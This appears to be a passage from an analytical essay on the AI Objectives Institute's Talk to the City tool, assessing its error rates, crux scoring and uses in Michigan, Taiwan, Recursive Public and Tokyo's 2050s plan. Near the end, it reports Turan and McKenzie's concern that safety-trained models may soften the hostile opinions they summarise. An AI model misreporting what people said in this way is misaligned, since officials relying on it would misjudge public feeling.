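The later version, described in the AI Objectives Institute's *tttc-turbo documentation*, sorts claims into topics and subtopics, and by the time of the 2024 card an LLM was following written instructions at every stage. Given the union's question, an LLM can identify Farah's comment as an objection to Eli's proposal. But the result now depends more on whoever writes the instructions. AOI built the tool for leaders who want to avoid imposing their own frame, but it lets them suggest the main themes and set the number of clusters. If union officers suggested pay, safety and hours, complaints about the officers themselves might not clearly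 fit any topic. A suspicious member could rerun the published data with different instructions, but this takes some skill. AOI admitted that even uploading a spreadsheet and editing a prompt had intimidated some less technical users.

More recent versions tie each claim to an exact quotation. This guards against invented evidence, but a claim can still be wrong even when its quotation is real. Weights & Biases' *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype for analysing disagreement, tried on a small set of essays about AI. The prototype attributed to the AI researcher Katja Grace the view that working on AI capabilities is crucial for alignment. The quotation came from her essay, but from a list of other people's opinions that she went on to address. The same error would attribute to Gus the view that heat is part of the job. Longer quotations would make such errors easier to spot, and users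 can also adjust quotation length.

For each subtopic, the prototype asks the LLM to write a statement, called a crux, that would best split the participants, and to assign each person to one side. The prototype then compares cruxes in pairs. A person scores 1 for agreeing with one crux and disagreeing with the other, 0 for giving the same answer to both, and 0.5 if their view on either is unknown.

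These scores can mislead, partly because missing answers can add more to the total than a real difference of opinion. Suppose the union's other crux is whether cooling the loading dock should come before everything else. Dana and Gus agree that it should, while Eli and Farah haven't mentioned it. Paired with the rota crux, Dana scores 0 and the others score 0.5 each, a total of 1.5. If all four had answered both questions and only one had agreed with one crux and disagreed with the other, the total would be 1. And if two members supported both proposals while two opposed both, the total would be 0, even though the union was evenly split on each. The scores show which statements divide people along different lines. Another view in the prototype counts the people on each side, which is a better way to find the most divisive statements.

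### The Michigan test

AOI's most detailed test, run with the nonprofit Silent Cry, used interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, nishio's summary of AOI's account, lists twelve participants, ten of whom had been in prison, and about eight hours of video recorded in July and August 2023. Gallagher, of AOI, later said that many had trouble finding housing and struggled with access to technology after long sentences.

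The team transcribed the videos, removed filler words and the interviewer's remarks, and used GPT-4 Turbo to find topics and extract claims. Each participant then reviewed the report and flagged claims that were inaccurate, in the wrong place or inappropriate. AOI edited or deleted the flagged claims.

The model extracted 529 claims, more than one for every minute of video. According to the process card, 4.91 per cent of them, or about 26, were flagged as inaccurate or miscategorised, or were removed. The card also gives a "revised error rate" of 2.84 per cent, or about 15 claims, which AOI defines as the share of claims removed, not the share still wrong after correction. Apparently the other 11 or so could be repaired.

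This is a good result, since the participants knew what they had meant and were well placed to notice the model's errors. The interviewer also thought the topics were sensible. But the sample was small. Even if every claim were an independent test, a true error rate anywhere from about 3 to 7 per cent would fit the result, and the real uncertainty is larger because the claims came from only twelve people. The model also used words that the community avoids, such as "convict", so a reader could find an otherwise accurate claim offensive.

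The larger problem is that AOI counted mistakes among the claims the model extracted, not the opinions it missed. If the interviews contained 700 distinct opinions, the model would have missed at least 171 of them, and the error rate would still be 4.91 per cent. A participant might notice that a favourite point was missing, but flagging bad claims doesn't show how many opinions were left out. To count those, someone would have to go through some of the interviews without seeing the model's output, list every opinion, and compare that list with the model's claims.

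The test also didn't compare the tool with human analysts. AOI was planning to compare it with older text-sorting software, which would show whether an LLM improved on those methods but not whether it matched a careful person. The Michigan test was also smaller than the uses the tool was built for. It covered eight hours of video, which one researcher can watch, while the tool was built to handle tens of thousands of replies, more than anyone can read carefully in an afternoon.

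There doesn't seem to be a newer published evaluation of Talk to the City. Studies of similar LLM methods suggest that omissions are worth checking for. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared human researchers with two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers found nine themes and each version found six. Three of the researchers' themes were missing from both versions' results. The researchers' themes focused more on emotional distress and personal context, while the models' focused more on systems and procedures. For the union, a theme about temperature policy might similarly leave out Gus's fear of fainting.

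*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) similarly found that the LLM attached more labels to each passage than a human annotator did, 2.33 against 1.85 on average, but grouped them into fewer and much larger themes. Larger themes may suit a reader who wants an overview, but they could hide a small group's concern. The results in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) were more encouraging, as the method recovered many of the core themes in policy reports written by people. But the study raised concerns about unrepresentative data and unreliable summaries, and recommended the method as a complement to traditional research.

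None of these studies used Talk to the City, and human analysts also overlook things and disagree about themes. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current model would probably make fewer of the errors AOI counted in Michigan. It might also overlook less, but someone would have to measure that.

### What the numbers in a report mean

Across its reports up to May 2024, AOI found that up to 10 per cent of claims were redundant or in the wrong place. The figure from Michigan was lower, but participants there were not specifically asked to flag duplicates. Duplicates matter because the reports put the most common topics first. In a report with 100 claims, ten duplicates could all fall in one subtopic and give it 20 claims instead of 10.

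The report's accuracy also depends on who replies. Suppose 40 per cent of the union's members work nights, and half of them would complain about the lack of a late bus, compared with 5 per cent of day workers. Then 23 per cent of all members would complain. But if 340 day workers and only 60 night workers reply, the complaint appears in about 47 of 400 replies, or 12 per cent. Even if the model made no mistakes, the report would show about half the real level of concern. AOI lists a sufficiently representative sample among the tool's assumptions, so the union is responsible for getting one.

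Even with a perfect sample, a report shows how many people raised a point, not how many support it. Eli never mentioned heat but might well rank it first if asked. A union that wanted to know how many members would strike over the loading dock would have to hold a vote. AOI rules out uses that need secure, verified counts, such as voting with identity checks. The code can limit Google Sheet submissions to one per email address, but people can have several addresses.

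Given McKenzie's argument, the tool's most important limit is that participants don't talk to each other. Eli and Farah each give their reasons to the software, and neither has to answer the other. AOI acknowledges on the card that automated analysis can't replace human discussion, and that the tool lacks the back-and-forth that helps people find common ground. McKenzie has called Talk to the City a "discourse analysis tool" and said AOI had not yet built in the repeated loop that would help a conversation develop. In the Foresight talk, McKenzie hoped that later versions would track how preferences change and help groups organise and reflect.

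A union could run such a loop itself by sending its members the report, asking what they think of a fixed rota with a voluntary list for late shifts, and analysing the new replies. Farah might then point out that supervisors would give the late shifts to their friends, and Eli might suggest a rule for sharing out those shifts.

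## Where Talk to the City has been used since 2023 and what the uses show

Recursive Public was a 2023 experiment in consulting people about AI. Its organisers wanted the results of each consultation to feed into the next, because AI changes too quickly for one consultation to settle much. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with AOI and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that organises online consultations on public policy. OpenAI paid for it through a programme that funded ten teams.

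### Recursive Public

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project had 528 participants in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. These add up to 1,067, but the paper also reports that "700+" people took part in the online consultations and doesn't explain the difference.

The international group had the open task of proposing priorities for governing AI and voting on them using Polis. Of 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70 per cent agreement and 171 reached 90 per cent. Many were easy to agree with. For example, 77 people agreed and 3 disagreed that the public needs educating about the benefits and limits of generative AI.

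The other two groups discussed whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on where people use it. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements reached 70 per cent agreement, but in the youth group only 2 of 51 did. The young participants voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT giving different answers on women's rights in different countries. They also voted 144 to 106 in favour of AI tools reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries, and a company would struggle to follow both results.

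The team kept the 250 international statements that had more than five votes and on which more than 75 per cent of voters gave the same answer, then used Talk to the City to group them by meaning. Devine and colleagues describe the resulting clusters on geopolitics and international governance as more divisive than the one on digital rights. That judgement is only relative, since the filter had already removed the statements that divided voters most. The tool gave two clusters nearly identical names about AI and environmental sustainability, so an analyst renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism".

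Separately, the team asked Anthropic's model Claude to summarise the youth discussion, and reported that the result aligned strongly with the human summaries. The published figures give some reason to doubt this. Claude sorted 54 statements into three themes and listed at most 104 disagreements for any theme. One statement, that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, drew 195 disagreements, so the theme totals can't be correct sums of the votes. Claude also found the most consensus behind universal principles, while the human analysts found participants split about evenly. The exercise used an early model and a different method from Talk to the City's.

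Devine and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They recruited through social media, newsletters and professional contacts. The international participants came from 52 countries, but 52 per cent were from the UK, about 65 per cent were men, and about half worked in or around AI. Only the Taiwanese group met in person, with around 40 people attending. Most importantly, no decision depended on the outcome. Earlier vTaiwan consultations had led to decisions by Taiwan's parliament, but this one ended with a report to OpenAI. The team recommended building the next pilot around one specific decision by a company.

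### Taiwan's assembly on AI

In late 2023 the Taiwan AI Academy ran the AI Assembly, a series of five workshops on language models, medical data, data sharing, education and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains). More than 400 people took part, and the organisers collected over 2,000 opinions. According to Turan and McKenzie's *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (2024), the organisers transcribed the discussions, sorted the opinions with GPT-4, and then used Talk to the City and Polis to produce online summaries.

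The tool picked out themes that ran across the workshops, such as society and culture. Turan and McKenzie expected a human analyst would have kept more closely to the five set topics, but nobody wrote a report by hand for comparison. The tool's report was also long, with up to ten subtopics per topic, the most AOI allowed.

Shorter lists create a different problem, because the model starts to merge ideas that only partly overlap. One version combined two questions, whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer trips to hospital and whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients there. A hospital planning its clinics needs to know about the first, while the second is about patients being left alone.

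AOI and Taiwan's digital ministry interviewed several people who had used other online deliberation tools. The interviewees thought Talk to the City explained the context of the issues better than those tools did. Turan and McKenzie also conclude that it ensured a broader range of voices was heard, but a few interviews can't establish that. They don't name any decision that the AI Assembly changed.

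The ministry also used the tool for a consultation on same-sex marriage and to analyse the presidential candidates' positions from their past interviews. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, wanted officials to try it on their own discussions before using it with the public. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang warned that the tool would be "just a glorified focus group" unless it could find or create statements that bridge a disagreement.

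Turan and McKenzie's paper also covers the Michigan interviews and a trial with the Mina Foundation, which oversees a blockchain project. Mina planned to let members vote on proposals and to use Talk to the City to explain the votes. In the trial, fewer than half the members responded, and many of those who did gave no reasons for their votes, so the tool had little to analyse. People had talked at length in the Taiwanese workshops, where the discussion drew them out, and in Michigan, where they hoped to change policies that affected their lives.

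### From a Tokyo campaign to the city's long-term plan

Volunteers brought the tool to Japan. On 31 May 2024, Nishio ran it on public comments about AI and copyright that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected. Nishio's page on the tool describes this as an experiment and reports no effect on the agency's policy. It also mentions that the broadcaster Nippon TV used the tool in an election special where incumbent politicians answered live questions. Nishio has also documented how the tool groups opinions.

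By then Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer, was preparing to run for governor of Tokyo without the support of an established party. In *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*, Nishio recalls introducing Anno to Haruyuki Seki, who suggested Talk to the City. According to Nishio's *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*, Anno published two reports in June that were made with the tool, one on reactions to his candidacy and one on issues before the Tokyo assembly. Anno called the general approach "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting.

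Anno came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes, but Talk to the City was only one of his tools. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream, and a manifesto that anyone could propose changes to on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anno accepted 87 of the proposals. One of them, public funding for vaccinating pregnant women against the respiratory virus RSV, entered his platform within a day. There is no comparable example of a policy change that came through Talk to the City during the campaign.

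Yuriko Koike, the governor Anno had run against, then adopted the method. Anno became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, which provides technology for the city's administration. Slides from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *知事記者会見* (2024), a press conference by the governor, show that on 22 November 2024 the city asked people what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s. People could reply by form, email, post or a hashtag on X. After receiving 11,388 submissions in three weeks, the city extended the deadline by a week and added a second hashtag, which means roughly "tell Yuriko".

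The final count was 27,915 opinions. The city says only that it used AI to group, summarise and display them. Nishio, in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, names Talk to the City as one of the methods and links to GovTech Tokyo's own copy of the code.

This is the clearest case of the tool contributing to an official decision. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, a summary of the opinions and how the city used them, says that the city reorganised the policy areas in its long-term plan based on the analysis. It created an area for young people and separated parenting from children, and tourism from culture and entertainment. Nishio attributes the new tourism area to the large number of opinions about tourism.

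New headings matter to a bureaucracy, but they are a modest change, and it is hard to tell whether officials would have made them anyway. They also don't show whether the city did what people asked. Some of the opinions about tourism were complaints that foreign visitors were crowding residents out, yet the first strategy under the new heading is to develop tourism further. The city's summary sets each group of opinions beside related strategies, but it doesn't show whether officials changed anything because of a complaint.

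Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025, and his party, Team Mirai, has since built other tools, including an AI interviewer that asks people to explain their answers and then tests their views on specific cases. It had conducted more than 8,200 interviews by early December 2025. Turan and McKenzie had suggested this kind of questioning to remedy the short replies they got at Mina, and said AOI was developing a similar feature.

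### The virtuous circle

Turan and McKenzie wrote their paper for IE University in Spain, as part of a series that Microsoft supported. They worry that democratic institutions will seem too slow to handle crises, including those AI creates, and that people will lose trust and stop taking part. LLM tools could reverse this by letting governments consult more people, faster and in more depth. Governments would then make better decisions, including about AI. Better-governed AI would benefit society and support better decision-making tools, in what they call a "virtuous circle".

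For this to work, a consultation has to reach many people and improve a decision on a matter that affects how AI develops. The table compares the main uses.

| Use | Participation | Was it about AI? | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Public, 2023 | About 1,000 people | Yes | None known |
| Michigan interviews, 2023 | 12 people | No | None known |
| Taiwan's AI Assembly, 2023 | More than 400 people | Yes | None known |
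| Mina Foundation trial, by 2024 | Under half of members | No | None known |
| Anno's campaign reports, 2024 | Not stated | No | None known from this tool |
| Tokyo's 2050s plan, 2024–25 | 27,915 opinions | Only in part | Policy areas reorganised |

The evidence is strongest that Talk to the City can handle a large number of responses. Tokyo's staff could have read all 27,915 opinions themselves, but at two minutes each it would have taken about 930 hours. The evidence that the tool improves decisions is weaker. Tokyo changed its headings, but nobody has shown that the new plan is better than the one officials would have written without the tool. The two consultations that were mainly about AI were not tied to any decision they could have changed.

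The most complete example of public discussion feeding into how an AI behaves comes from Taiwan. Tang told Turan that the ministry was using transcripts of two public workshops to align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, by a method like Anthropic's, which trains a model to follow written principles. But Tang also said that preparing the transcripts took a lot of careful human reading and summarising. The example therefore supports the idea that deliberation can shape AI, but it provides little evidence about whether Talk to the City helps.

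Turan and McKenzie also describe how training meant to make AI safer could make it worse at informing governments. Developers use people's ratings to train models to be less offensive, and a model trained this way may soften the opinions it is supposed to report. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies oppose a new refugee hostel in hostile language, and the model rewrites half of them as concerns about local services. Officials would think hostility was half as common as it is, and might be unprepared for the reaction when the hostel opened.

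### Summaries in place of discussion

In July 2026, DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, published a broader criticism, *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. In it, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that deliberation is valuable partly because it gives people practice in reasoning, listening and reaching a shared judgement. If an LLM sorts a group's ideas into themes and presents them as "what you said", people lose some of that practice and may not feel that the result is theirs. One facilitator told them that sorting ideas together was the heart of the process. Another practitioner compared the AI's contribution to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they had said.

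They also criticize the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to bridge people's opposing views without those people talking to each other. But they don't reject AI summaries altogether. At a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, people deliberated in seven languages, and each received a summary in their own language, checked by a facilitator, to discuss and revise. This is not a neutral example, because the software came from Dembrane, a company that one of the paper's four authors co-founded.

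The evidence for harm is still limited. It consists largely of facilitators' observations and research on other tasks. In one study, people who had used AI for ten minutes did worse at maths and reading comprehension once they lost access to it. Chwalisz and colleagues describe the link between stronger deliberative skills and better decisions as a hypothesis, and call for research to measure how different designs affect those skills.

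How much the criticism applies to Talk to the City depends on what would have happened without the tool. The people who sent the 27,915 opinions to Tokyo were never going to discuss them with each other, so the tool mostly replaced reading that officials would have done. The criticism is more serious for Taiwan's AI Assembly, where people had met and could have worked out the themes together. Turan and McKenzie suggest that participants write their own brief summary and compare it with the model's, and that they confirm the model has described their views correctly. Both steps would preserve some of the work that Chwalisz and colleagues want people to do, but would take up some of the time the tool saves.

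Text also loses tone of voice and feeling. AOI's use of video in Michigan partly addresses this, since many viewers said the clips helped them understand the speakers better than a transcript did. But the software still had to choose the clips. One woman who couldn't find housing after prison moved into an abandoned house and repaired it over several years, until the owner signed it over to her. No version of the report included her story among the quotations about housing.

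Shutaro Aoyama, one of Anno's colleagues, has made a similar criticism of a tool that Aoyama helped build, which asks people questions to help them work out their own views. Aoyama, quoted by Chwalisz and colleagues, calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that a well-designed interface can put words in people's mouths.

### Who answers and who decides

None of these consultations drew a random sample of the public, and the Tokyo one included opinions from people who live elsewhere. Devine and colleagues defend the practice by citing vTaiwan's principle of having the right "voices in the room". When vTaiwan discussed Uber, it made sure to include Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers. According to Schneier and Sanders, Anno says he uses the tools to discover a range of views, not to count votes.

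This is a good reply when one person's idea is enough, as with the RSV vaccine, but it is less convincing when the result depends partly on how many people raise a point. Talk to the City puts the topics with the most claims first, and if Nishio is right, Tokyo gave tourism its own heading because so many people wrote about it. A well-organised group could get a heading in the same way. One solution would be to let anyone contribute ideas and then ask a randomly selected assembly to judge them.

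Recursive Public shows how the "democracy washing" that Curtis and colleagues feared could happen even when the organisers are sincere. OpenAI could point to a consultation of around 1,000 people without having promised to do anything the participants asked. The organisers themselves wrote that future deliberations would need a clear connection to outcomes that matter to participants. Mina's planned rules provide a stronger connection, because a near-unanimous vote would settle a proposal.

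Anno keeps the final decision for himself, but people can see which suggestions he accepts. This matters more once AI makes it easier to contribute. A chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed change greatly increased the number of suggestions for Team Mirai's manifesto, and also the number the party did not accept. Of about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent came through the chatbot, and the party accepted 190 of those, or about 2 per cent. It accepted 158 of the roughly 200 that came without the chatbot, though some of these may have been technical corrections.

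After visiting Taiwan, Anno concluded that people tire of taking part unless they can see politicians act on what they said. He also reported that use of Join, the Taiwanese government's own consultation platform, had shrunk since Tang left office. Governments can't accept every suggestion, but they can say which ones they have turned down. Tokyo came closer to doing this in a conventional consultation on its draft plan in early 2025. The consultation drew only 261 submissions, making 582 points, and the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *意見募集結果* prints the city's replies beside them. When someone asked for a city-run children's centre in Tama, in the west of Tokyo, the city replied only that it would bear the request in mind. That answer was weak, but it at least showed the person that the city hadn't agreed to the request.
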